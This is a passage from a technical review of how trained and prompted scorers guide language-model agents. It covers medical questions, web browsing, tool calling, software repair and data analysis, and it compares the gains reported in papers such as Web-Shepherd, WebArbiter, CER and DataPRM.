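The verifiers above are ordinary language models with a prompt. A scorer trained for the job may depend more on which model wrote its training solutions. In *Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning*, Sohn, Sternal and colleagues (2026) tested such a scorer on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. Their scorer has 4 billion parameters and learned only from solutions written by Qwen3-4B. The much larger Qwen3-235B used medical documents to label the steps of those solutions as correct or incorrect. The scorer also retrieves documents before it rates a step, but the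 model it guides never sees them.

The researchers used the scorer to guide six models by beam search, keeping the best four of 64 partial solutions at every step. For comparison, the models also answered by majority vote over 64 complete solutions. The last column gives the gain over a single solution as a share of that solution's error rate.

| Model | Single solution | Majority vote | Guided | Gain over single | Errors removed |
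|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.4 | 31.9 | 54.1 | 25.7 | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.2 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 25.0 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.0 | 74.9 | 25.4 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.0 | 66.2 | 79.1 | 23.1 | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (source of the data) | 72.7 | 74.8 | 81.9 | 9.2 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 75.1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 46% |

The four smallest models gained 23 to 26 points and the two largest gained 9 and 15. Much of this difference reflects how much room each model had to improve, since the share of errors removed shows no steady trend with size. Qwen3-4B had the smallest gain in points and the smallest share of errors removed, although the scorer was trained on its solutions. As in the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the scorer also worked well with models whose solutions it had not been trained on.

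The smallest models may have gained so much because MedQA is multiple-choice. Even a model that is nearly guessing will often produce the right option at least once in 64 candidates, and a scorer with medical documents can then pick it. The weakest agents in the AgentRM experiment didn't have this advantage on SciWorld's long tasks.

Controls on Qwen3-4B show where its gain came from. Accuracy was 76.7% with an untrained scorer that had access to the documents, the same as when Qwen3-4B read the documents itself and its answers were combined by majority vote. Training the scorer raised accuracy to 81.9%. When the trained scorer rated only finished solutions, accuracy was at most 77.6%, so rating steps while the model was still writing added at least 4.3 points. The other five models had no similar controls, so it isn't clear how much of their gains came from the documents.

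Other trained scorers have transferred less easily. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on one generation of models had difficulty with responses from newer models but relatively little with responses from older ones. Newer models' errors may be harder to detect, though unfamiliar writing styles could also contribute.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attributes trained scorers' tendency to accept wrong steps to their training data. In PRM800K, a common set of labelled mathematics solutions, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are. A scorer that learns from each label separately sees mostly correct steps and ends up accepting too many wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading process reward model, accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong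 ones.

They also proved that wrongly accepted solutions limit the accuracy of best-of-N. With a yes-or-no scorer, accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct as the number of samples grows. If half of a generator's solutions were correct and the rates just given applied to whole solutions, accuracy would level off at 58%. Process reward models give graded scores, so choosing the highest-rated solution could do better or worse than this.

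The PRISM method trains the scorer on pairs of correct and wrong next steps for the same partial solution. It creates extra wrong steps by presenting a later step from the same solution too early. Retraining raised the share of wrong steps the scorer rejected from 31% to 53%, but lowered the share of correct steps it accepted from 95% to 87%. In the same example, the limit would rise to 65%.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested the scorer on generators from its own Qwen family and on Llama-3.2-3B, a model unfamiliar to it. PRISM improved best-of-N selection for both, and more for Llama. This suggests that the original scorer's overly high scores did more harm when the solutions came from an unfamiliar model. But the test used only 100 mathematics problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points.

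These results are compatible with the advantage of cross-family verification. A verifier from another family is less likely to share the generator's mistakes, but a trained scorer may misjudge solutions in a style missing from its training data. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the scorer was trained.

### What may carry over to agents

In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-turbo may have gained so little on WebShop because its errors were harder to detect. On long tasks, a strong agent can gain more than a weak one even if the scorer catches fewer of its mistakes, so AgentRM's results don't rule out the same effect.

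Unlike the models in these experiments, agents get evidence from their environment. GPT-4o's solution to the prime-number problem was convincing because nothing in the text contradicted its false premise. A shopping agent that wrongly assumes a pair of sandals costs less than 50 dollars will soon open a page showing the price. A scorer that reads the page can reject the attempt without finding the flaw in the agent's reasoning. Many agent tasks, like Sudoku, are also easier to check than to carry out. For these reasons, error detection may decline less with agent strength than it does with model strength in mathematics.

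Evidence from the environment gives a scorer this advantage only if it is available when the scorer is used and the scorer has learned to use it. Step-level selection scores an action before it is executed, so the scorer can't use the action's result. AgentRM's scorer worked almost as well without observations as with them, which suggests that it made little use of them.

Agent tasks also put demands on a scorer that short reasoning problems do not. *PRInTS*, by Lee, Prasad and colleagues, argues that process reward models built for short reasoning miss important aspects of an agent's search for information, such as how well it uses tools and interprets their results. These models also work less well as the record of a long task grows. When a scorer approves a wrong action, the agent carries it out and has to continue from the result. Lu and colleagues leave tasks with several rounds of interaction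 to future research.

To test whether detection declines for agents, researchers would need to measure the scorer on each agent's own wrong actions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends this for verifiers in general, because a scorer can be excellent at detecting random or artificial errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make.

If detection is worse for a stronger agent, developers could give the scorer less influence. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies the model's own probability of a solution by the verifier's score raised to a power, and a higher power gives the verifier more influence. If the verifier rates a wrong solution 1.5 times too high, that solution becomes 1.5 times too likely relative to the others at a power of 1, and about five times too likely at a power of 4. Step-level selection, as Zhai and colleagues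 used it, has no such setting, so the scorer decides every choice even when it is barely more accurate than chance.

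## Web-browsing agents guided step by step

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong choice did no harm because the agent worked in a simulator or on a written problem. On real websites some actions can't be undone, so a scorer has to judge an action before the agent takes it. *Web-Shepherd*, which presents a scorer trained for web browsing, and two other papers tested step-level selection on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. Two of the trained scorers guided both a weaker and a stronger agent.

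Choosing among finished attempts can do worse than tree search even when every action can be undone. Koh and colleagues compared the method with their own tree search on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, using the same prompted GPT-4o as the scorer. Choosing among finished attempts levelled off at a 30% success rate with about seven attempts. Tree search reached 32% with roughly the computation of five attempts, and 37% with a larger budget. But tree search is also unsafe where actions are final, and it is expensive. *Web-Shepherd* puts the cost of running it with GPT-4o on all 812 WebArena tasks at about $14,000. A small scorer that evaluates proposed actions without executing them avoids both problems.

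### Scoring an action against a checklist

Web-Shepherd first turns the user's request into a checklist of about three to five subgoals. For each candidate action it writes a short assessment, then marks every subgoal "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score uses the model's probabilities for these labels:

$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of subgoals. The scorer can also write several assessments and average their scores.

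The table applies the formula to a click on the sandals, with an invented checklist and invented probabilities.

| Subgoal | Yes | In Progress | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find anti-slip sandals | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Check that they cost less than 50 dollars | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Choose black | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Buy them | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.50. If a click on the pumps earned credits of 0.25, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, its score would be 0.175, and the agent would click the sandals.

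The scorer has versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its training data contain 40,000 pairs of actions, one correct and one rejected. People demonstrated the correct actions on websites from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real sites, and several models supplied the rejected ones. GPT-4o wrote the checklists. The training data did not include the WebArena sites.

### One scorer with two agents

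Both agents used step-level selection with five candidates. The table gives success rates on WebArena-Lite, with the gain over the unguided agent in brackets.

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 31.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.24 (+0.6) | 26.67 (−4.8) |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | 32.12 (+8.5) | 36.97 (+5.5) |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 34.55 (+10.9) | 39.39 (+7.9) |

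The abstract of *Web-Shepherd* gives the 10.9 points as its lead over GPT-4o-mini as a scorer, but in the results they are the gain over the unguided agent. The lead over GPT-4o-mini as a scorer is 10.3 points when GPT-4o-mini has a checklist and 18.8 when it doesn't, because its scoring without a checklist lowered the agent's success rate to 15.75%.

With the larger Web-Shepherd, GPT-4o-mini solved 18 more tasks and GPT-4o, the stronger agent, solved 13 more. The first gain is about 2.2 standard errors and the second about 1.5, so the five-task difference between them is far too small to show that stronger agents benefit less. The guided GPT-4o-mini also solved five more tasks than GPT-4o did alone. On the code-hosting site, however, GPT-4o solved 15 of 32 tasks with the larger Web-Shepherd, compared with 18 alone.

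Web-Shepherd's written feedback is less useful to the agent than its scores. When GPT-4o-mini instead revised an action after reading the feedback, its success rate rose only to 27.88%.

In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on data from the same collection but had it compare two actions at a time. WebArbiter summarises the page, writes weighted criteria for the decision, compares the actions and names the better one. A knockout tournament of these comparisons reduces five candidates to one. The researchers first trained WebArbiter to imitate analyses by OpenAI's reasoning model o3, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

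With guidance from WebArbiter's 7-billion-parameter version, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 23.48% to 40.52% and GPT-4o's from 31.90% to 47.01%. These gains of 17.0 and 15.1 points eliminated 22% of each agent's failures. The two guided agents still scored 6.5 points apart, whereas the guided agents in the WebShop experiment by Zhai and colleagues had nearly equal scores.

The exact size of these gains is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues copied the unguided scores from the earlier paper, and their percentages for the five sites fit 155 tasks, not 165. Counting the ten missing tasks as failures would give WebArbiter's agents success rates of 38.2% and 43.6%, and would shrink their lead over Web-Shepherd from about 6 points to about 4. The setups also differ in other ways, since GPT-4o guided by GPT-4o-mini scored 26.67% in the earlier experiment and 33.03% in the later one.

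GPT-4o-mini gained 2 to 3 points more than GPT-4o in all three comparisons with trained scorers. With the tree search by Koh and colleagues, Llama-3-70B gained more than the stronger GPT-4o agent on VisualWebArena (9.1 points versus 7.5), but GPT-4o gained more on WebArena. These browsing results suggest that one scorer can help a weaker and a stronger agent by similar amounts, but two agents per experiment are too few to establish a trend.

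### Ranking actions on unfamiliar sites

Zhang and colleagues built WebPRMBench to test scorers without running an agent. It contains 1,150 decisions, each with one correct action and four wrong ones. In the table, the first number is the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the correct action above a wrong one. The second is the share of decisions in which it ranks the correct action above all four wrong ones. Random rankings would score 50% and 20%.

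| Scorer | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 86.7 / 73.7 | 68.3 / 43.9 | 55.9 / 30.0 | 54.6 / 25.5 |
| WebArbiter, 7 billion | 97.1 / 89.5 | 88.4 / 68.7 | 89.2 / 70.0 | 82.1 / 70.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.7 / 50.9 | 78.2 / 56.7 | 89.2 / 73.3 | 81.4 / 46.7 |
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 62.4 | 84.8 / 71.6 | 81.7 / 63.3 | 81.1 / 64.6 |

Both trained scorers learned from Mind2Web. On WorkArena, which consists of tasks in workplace software, Web-Shepherd does little better than guessing. WebArbiter also loses accuracy away from its training sites, but much less. (AssistantBench contributes only 30 decisions, so its figures are imprecise.)

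The researchers blame Web-Shepherd's checklists, which favour the usual route through a site. In one task, the agent must find the merge request behind a broken link and reply to it. Web-Shepherd chose to open a merge request from the list, because opening any of them looks like progress on a checklist. WebArbiter chose to search for the right one first.

A scorer can also learn patterns that hold only on the sites it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model, the share of decisions in which it ranked the correct action first rose from 39% to 86% on Mind2Web but fell from 43% to 36% on WebArena. Only the version that first learned to reason from explicit criteria improved greatly on both.

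In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with agents that call software tools. Their benchmark has 984 decisions, each with one correct and one plausible but wrong action. Web-Shepherd averaged 49.2%, about the same as guessing. They also trained scorers from Qwen3-4B and tested them on GTA, a set of tool tasks absent from the training data. Training the model to copy the right answers lowered its accuracy on GTA from 63.5% to 38.1%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning reached 84.7%. Reinforcement learning helped transfer here but harmed it in the other experiment, so the choice of algorithm alone doesn't determine whether a scorer will work on unfamiliar tasks.

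### Why a better ranker can be a worse guide

GPT-4o-mini ranks the WebArena decisions in WebPRMBench more accurately than Web-Shepherd does. But when used as a guide on WebArena-Lite, it adds about one point at best, while the larger Web-Shepherd model adds 8 to 11. Different setups cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's smaller gain, because the Web-Shepherd paper reports results for both guides in the same setup.

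Web-Shepherd's accuracy varies greatly between benchmarks. On the 69 decisions from WebArena sites in WebRewardBench, a benchmark made by Web-Shepherd's developers, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.978. This measure averages scores of 1 when the correct action ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on, so Web-Shepherd must have ranked the correct action first at least 95% of the time. On WebPRMBench's decisions from the same sites, it did so only 44% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the reference checklist that WebRewardBench supplies for each task. Users' requests don't include a checklist, so in practice the scorer relies on one it writes itself, and *Web-Shepherd* reports that its checklists sometimes include features the website lacks, such as a filter.

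Decisions in a live attempt also differ from those in either benchmark. WebPRMBench's wrong actions come from a wide range of models, and any that might still work were removed. In a live attempt, all five candidates come from one model, and several of them may work, or none. The benchmark's correct actions come from the shortest successful attempts, so it seldom tests whether a scorer can help an agent recover from a mistake. Recovery matters in practice. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed 102 failed attempts by GPT 5.5 and found many scrolling loops, premature answers and half-completed forms.

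A benchmark that averages accuracy over single decisions also doesn't show how errors are distributed across tasks, which affects how many tasks the agent completes. Suppose a scorer chooses correctly at 80% of steps, and a task succeeds only if all five of its steps are right. The agent completes $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of tasks if the scorer's errors are independent, but 80% if they all occur in one-fifth of the tasks.

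Some errors can also repeat. In one live attempt, Zhang and colleagues found that WebArbiter ranked hovering over a to-do list button above clicking it because hovering seemed safer, but hovering did nothing on that page. A benchmark would count this as one wrong decision. In a live attempt, a scorer that keeps ranking harmless actions first could stall the agent until it runs out of steps.

Ranking accuracy is still informative when scorers differ widely and the test decisions resemble those the agent will face. Li and colleagues used scorers to choose among eight samples on GTA and on BFCL, another set of tool tasks. Scorers with higher accuracy on ToolPRMBench generally produced larger gains, and those with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse. Developers could use such a test to reject poor scorers before running an agent, but they would have to try two decent ones with the agent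 to choose between them.

### Predicting what an action will do

WebArbiter made its hovering mistake because it had no information about what the action would do. A separate model can supply this information by predicting the next page. Chae and colleagues had already shown that GPT-4o chooses web actions more accurately when it is given the actions' results. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a predictor to describe the differences that matter for the choice, since a full copy of the next page mostly repeats the current one.

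The predictor, built on Qwen3-8B, takes the current page and a proposed action as input and describes the result. A second model receives only this description and two real pages, and must pick the page that the action produced over one produced by an alternative. Reinforcement learning rewards the predictor when the second model picks correctly. On new examples, these descriptions identified the right page 81% of the time, compared with 48%, no better than guessing, for descriptions from a model trained on the same data to reproduce the next page in full.

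The researchers then ran GPT-4o on WebArena-Lite in three ways:

- Taking a single proposed action at each step, it succeeded on 13.94% of tasks.
- Choosing among five of its own proposals, it succeeded on 21.82%.
- Choosing among five of its own proposals with a predicted result for each, it succeeded on 28.48%.

GPT-4o ranked its own proposals in both guided runs, so the predictions were the only outside help. Letting the agent propose more actions and judge them itself added 7.9 points, and the predictions added another 6.7. The total gain is more than three standard errors, but the gain from the predictions is 11 tasks, or about 1.4 standard errors. Unlike Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter, the predictor also had the advantage of learning from attempts on WebArena's own sites. The experiment used only one agent, so it cannot show how the benefit changes with the agent's strength.

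Predicted results also helped smaller scorers. A Qwen2.5-7B scorer trained only to name the better action ranked the correct action first in 55.8% of WebPRMBench decisions, averaged over the four sources. With predicted results, it did so in 72.7%, close to WebArbiter's 74.6%, even though it wrote no analysis before choosing.

### Fine-tuned agents on the same tasks

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune small open models on the WebArena sites. After each round, the system generates new tasks modelled on the ones the agent failed. It keeps those with an estimated chance of success between 5% and 75%, to avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard. An outcome reward model classifies each attempt as a success or failure based on the actions and the final page. The training loss uses the identity between log-ratios and advantages, moving $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$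 for each action towards its estimated advantage.

| Agent | Improvement | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned with WebRL | 4.8 → 42.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | Fine-tuned with WebRL | 6.1 → 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | Own choice with predicted results | 13.9 → 28.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Guided by Web-Shepherd | 23.6 → 34.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Guided by WebArbiter | 23.5 → 40.5 |
| GPT-4o | Guided by WebArbiter | 31.9 → 47.0 |

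Fine-tuning produced much larger gains, but from much lower starting points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, trained with WebRL, reached 49.1%, slightly above the best guided agent. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) later set a new record on WebArena-Lite with a simpler method. The agent first imitates successful attempts, then practises on the sites with a reward that depends only on success. Its success rate also rose when it could take more steps, so a fine-tuned agent can benefit from extra computation during the task.

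The final scores are similar, but they were obtained under different conditions. Fine-tuned agents practise on the test websites, often on closely related tasks. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), for example, train on the other 647 WebArena tasks and note that the full set contains many similar ones. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter were not trained on these sites, so their gains are better evidence of how guidance works on an unfamiliar website. Guidance also takes more computation at each step, and WebArbiter's tournament requires four written comparisons in addition to the extra proposals.

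Without guidance, GPT-4o succeeded on 13.9% of tasks in the WebRL experiments and 31.5% in the Web-Shepherd experiments, so the setup strongly affects the scores. The best-matched comparison is between WebRL and the agent with predicted results, because unguided GPT-4o scored almost the same in both setups. In that comparison, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the guided GPT-4o by 14 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. WebArbiter's higher scores do not reverse this result, because its agents scored much higher even without the scorer. The experiments do not show how much a step-level scorer would add to an agent trained with WebRL, because Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter guided only agents without that training.

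Automatic grading adds further uncertainty. Gan and colleagues ran the much newer GPT 5.5 in four setups, and the benchmark's evaluator accepted only 26% to 31% of its attempts. When people reviewed the rejected attempts, they found that the agent had succeeded on another 5% to 8% of all tasks, often giving a correct answer in the wrong format. They did not review the accepted attempts, so the evaluator may also have accepted some failures. In one comparison, the evaluator accepted 49 attempts when the agent could take 15 steps and 43 when it could take 25. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so grading errors had caused almost all of the original 3.6-point difference. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-4o's gains with either trained scorer.

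## Coding and data-analysis agents

The browsing experiments mostly guided GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. Researchers have tested newer agents mainly on repairing software and analysing data, where one attempt can take dozens of steps. Agents that already solve more than half of their coding tasks still typically gain 6 to 13 points from guidance, but the gain depends heavily on the scorer.

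### How coding tasks differ

Most of the coding experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests, which check that the issue is resolved and that the rest of the program still works.

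Attempts are long, and a wrong idea early on can waste most of the steps. The agents trained in *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) took about 70 steps per issue. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Before the Rollout Ends* that agents recover from small slips, such as opening an irrelevant file, but rarely give up a mistaken theory of what caused the bug.

An agent can also run the program and any tests it can see or write. The output gives a scorer better evidence of progress than the agent's own account, though a program that passes these tests may still fail the hidden ones.

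Each attempt runs in its own container with the project and all the software it needs, so returning to an earlier state requires copying a lot of data. The containers published with *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) take up 6 terabytes for 2,438 tasks, or about 2.5 gigabytes each. Step-level selection avoids copying containers, just as it avoids resetting websites.

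### Written comments during the run

A second model can advise the agent instead of choosing among its actions. In SWE-PRM (2025), a strong proprietary model inspects a coding agent's work in progress and points out errors. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains small open models, called critics, to do the same job, drawing on SWE-PRM's error categories.

Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads the attempt and checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a command that keeps failing. It then adds a sentence or two of advice to the agent's context for each error it finds. Its instructions forbid it to supply commands or code. After step 100 of 150, the agent also gets reminders to submit its work in time.

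The table shows how one agent, Qwen3-32B, did with different critics.

| Critic | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8% |

A second round of training with preference learning added 0.6 to 5.0 points, depending on the agent, so the small critic brought Qwen3-32B to at most 16.4%. Using Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic tripled the agent's score but raised the cost per issue from 5 cents to 28 cents.

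The trained critics improved all six agents, by 5.6 to 16.0 points. GPT-OSS-120B, which is many times larger than its critic, gained 14.4 points. The advice sometimes saved money too. GPT-OSS-20B finished in fewer steps, which cut its cost per issue from 7 cents to 3.

These gains from advice are not comparable with gains from selection. Advice can lead the agent to an action it would never have proposed, so the oracle ceiling doesn't apply. Advice also passes on the critic's understanding of the bug, so some of the 18-point gain with Claude Opus 4.6 may reflect that it is a much better programmer than Qwen3-32B, even when it isn't allowed to write code.

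The untrained critic serves as a control for the effect of interruptions and reminders. With it, Qwen3-32B finished on time and submitted its work in 90.0% of runs, up from 74.8%, but the share of issues it solved rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

### Scoring unfinished attempts

Yao and colleagues returned to selection, but scored attempts before they ended. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), works in rounds:

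1. The agent produces eight continuations of 20 steps each.
2. A judge model compares them and writes weighted criteria for this issue and this stage, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug or tested its edit.
3. The judge rates every continuation on the same criteria. The score is the weighted average of the ratings.
4. The method drops continuations that score below the point they started from, and the agent extends the best of the rest.

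After a set number of steps, the agent completes only the top-rated attempt. The agent's own model rates the attempts, using notes on how to judge similar cases. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these notes from past attempts with known results. None of the notes came from the issue being judged, but more than half of those retrieved came from the same software project, so the method might do less well on an unfamiliar project.

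The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved when each method chose among eight candidates.

| Selection method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| OpenHands Critic, after 60 steps | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| SWE-RM, finished attempts | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Agent's own model with criteria, finished attempts | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| CER, after 20 steps | 64.8 | 68.6 |
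| CER, after 60 steps | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Hidden tests (oracle ceiling) | 76.2 | 78.6 |

The gains of 4.2 and 2.0 points reported in the abstract are relative to the best rival method. Compared with a random pick, CER gained 9.0 points for Nemotron and 6.9 for Qwen, about half of the oracle gain for each. The oracle gain is only an approximate ceiling, because it comes from eight independent attempts, while CER keeps branching from the best ones. Stopping after 20 steps gave Nemotron a 6.2-point gain with only 26% more tokens than a single attempt.

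CER used a different judge for each agent, so its results don't show how well one scorer transfers between agents. SWE-RM and OpenHands Critic are each a single trained model that scored both agents, so their results do. SWE-RM added 3.0 points for Nemotron and 3.1 for Qwen. OpenHands Critic added 1.8 points for Nemotron but lowered Qwen's result by 1.1. With 500 issues, none of these four changes is clearly distinguishable from chance.

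Yao and colleagues also swapped the judges' notes between the two agents on 100 issues. Nemotron solved one or two more issues with notes from Qwen, the stronger agent, than with its own, while Qwen solved five to seven fewer with Nemotron's notes. The sample is small, but the result suggests that guidance built from a weaker agent's attempts can mislead the judge of a stronger agent. In the WebShop experiment by Zhai and colleagues, however, a scorer trained on a weak agent helped stronger agents.

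### Why the cutoff has to be the same

A general process reward model should give meaningful scores at any point in an attempt. To test whether CER could do this, Yao and colleagues scored one Nemotron attempt per issue every 10 steps, without other attempts for comparison. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100. Each attempt's outcome was fixed, so the rise shows that the judge scored longer attempts higher whether or not they would succeed.

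The researchers then treated each score as a predicted probability of success and measured the error by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The error grew from 0.755 to 3.514. Always predicting 0.5 would give 0.693, so the scores were poor probabilities even at the start.

The drift does much less harm when all candidates have the same length. If the judge's score is the true chance of success plus an error shared by the whole group,

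$$s(h)=V(h)+b,$$

then $b$ cancels when the method compares two attempts, and the ranking is correct. But if one attempt has run for 20 steps and another for 80, the errors differ, and the longer attempt may win merely because it is longer. For the same reason, the score can't show at which step an attempt went wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore consider CER suitable for comparing attempts at a fixed length, but not as a general process reward model. They suggest that calibrating the scores separately for each step might remove the drift.

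Early scores can also serve as training rewards. Yao and colleagues had a stronger model prepare scoring criteria from past attempts with known test results, then trained Qwen 3.5 9B on scores for the first 40 steps of its attempts. Its success rate rose from 44.5% to 51.6%, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts and test results. Training on the early scores used about half as many tokens, not counting the preparation of the criteria.

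### Splitting the gain between training and selection

Pan and colleagues trained both an agent and a reward model on the same set of tasks, SWE-Gym, so the gain from each can be measured separately. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. They then trained an outcome reward model on attempts labelled by the tasks' tests. Using this model to choose among several attempts raised the score to 32.0%.

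Fine-tuning accounted for 13.6 points (54%) of the 25.0-point improvement, and selection for 11.4 (46%). The split could be different if selection were applied first. The original agent got stuck repeating the same action on 29.4% of the issues, so it might have given the scorer few good attempts to choose from.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) followed with a larger set of training tasks and combined two kinds of scorer, one that runs tests and one that only reads the attempt. Using both scorers brought its agent to 51%. The table shows later results for agents with their own scorers. Most come from a comparison by Han and colleagues, and the SWE-World figures come from *SWE-World* (2026). The last column gives the gain as a share of the agent's original failures.

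| Agent | Selection | Without → with | Gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym-32B | 16 attempts | 34.4 → 49.4 | 15.0 | 23% |
| DeepSWE-32B | 16 attempts | 42.2 → 59.0 | 16.8 | 29% |
| SWE-Lego-32B | 16 attempts | 52.6 → 58.8 | 6.2 | 13% |
| SWE-World, 32B | 8 attempts | 55.0 → 68.2 | 13.2 | 29% |
| SWE-Master-32B | 8 attempts | 61.4 → 70.8 | 9.4 | 24% |
| SWE-TRACE-4B | Step-level | 38.9 → 40.7 | 1.8 | 3% |
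| SWE-TRACE-30B | Step-level | 63.5 → 71.2 | 7.7 | 21% |

The agents used different scorers and numbers of attempts, so the table can't isolate the effect of agent strength. It does show that selection can still help after fine-tuning. SWE-Master-32B and SWE-TRACE-30B both solved more than 60% of issues after training, and selection removed more than a fifth of their remaining failures. Even with selection, neither reached the 74.2% that Gemini 3 Pro scored without it in the same comparison, and none of these experiments tested guidance on an agent that strong.

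The gain depends heavily on the quality of the scorer. *SWE-World* also tested two older scorers, from R2E-Gym and OpenHands, on its agent's attempts. They raised the agent's score from 55.0% to only 59.4% and 59.6%, about a third of the gain from the newer scorer. With the R2E-Gym scorer, choosing from more than about five attempts brought no further improvement.

SWE-TRACE is the closest successor to SWE-Gym here, since it also trains both the agent and the scorer. For each issue, a model writes criteria, such as which functions the fix should change, and the scorer rates how well an attempt meets them. The 30-billion-parameter agent scored 59.2% after imitation, 63.5% after reinforcement learning, and 71.2% once step-level selection was added. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 37.8%, 38.9% and 40.7% at the same stages. For both agents, selection raised the score more than reinforcement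 learning did.

The larger agent's gain from selection is about 2.6 standard errors, while the smaller agent's could be due to chance. Both gains are less certain because, according to the paper's formula, the model that writes the criteria receives the issue's test suite as well as its description. If the suite includes the hidden tests, the scorer uses information that would not be available for a new bug.

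### Errors that raise no alarm

Data analysis poses a different problem for a scorer, because code can run without errors and still give a wrong result. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to draw a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map of deforestation. The program printed a message that the picture had been saved, but the zone was missing. A general process reward model accepted the step. Such models also heavily penalise harmless errors, such as guessing a wrong column name, even though the error message helps the agent learn what the file contains.

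Qiu and colleagues' scorer, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and checks each of the agent's steps by running its own code on the data. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent can recover from and 0 for one that ruins the analysis. The researchers trained it on more than 7,000 examples rated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. People checked 100 of these ratings and found 86 correct.

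They tested it with one agent, Qwen3-235B, on DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Selection method | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Agent's own model as scorer | 35.6 | 37.6 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| DataPRM | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

The abstract reports a gain of 11.28 points over the unguided agent, but a majority vote achieves most of that without a scorer. With 16 attempts, DataPRM beats the vote by 2.9 points, or 13 questions. The mathematics scorer, 18 times DataPRM's size, did worse with 16 attempts than with 8, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that it rates highly.

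DataPRM's ability to run code helped less than its design suggests. A version that only reasoned in text scored 38.9%, with nine fewer correct answers than the full version. Qiu and colleagues guided only one agent, so their results don't show whether weaker or stronger agents would gain more.

*AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested written advice on two agents in data-science competitions from Kaggle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the agent's work every ten turns against a list of common faults, and could run its own checks. In one competition, a wrong file path had made the agent load all 158,538 voice clips as silence. No error appeared, but the reviewer noticed that every clip had the same predicted probabilities, and the agent fixed the path.

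In one attempt at each of 38 easier competitions, advice raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's average leaderboard percentile from 48.4 to 56.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 36.9 to 44.7. The gains are almost equal, although the original list of faults came only from Qwen's attempts. Qwen improved less when reviews came every 5 turns (52.7) or every 20 turns (49.9).

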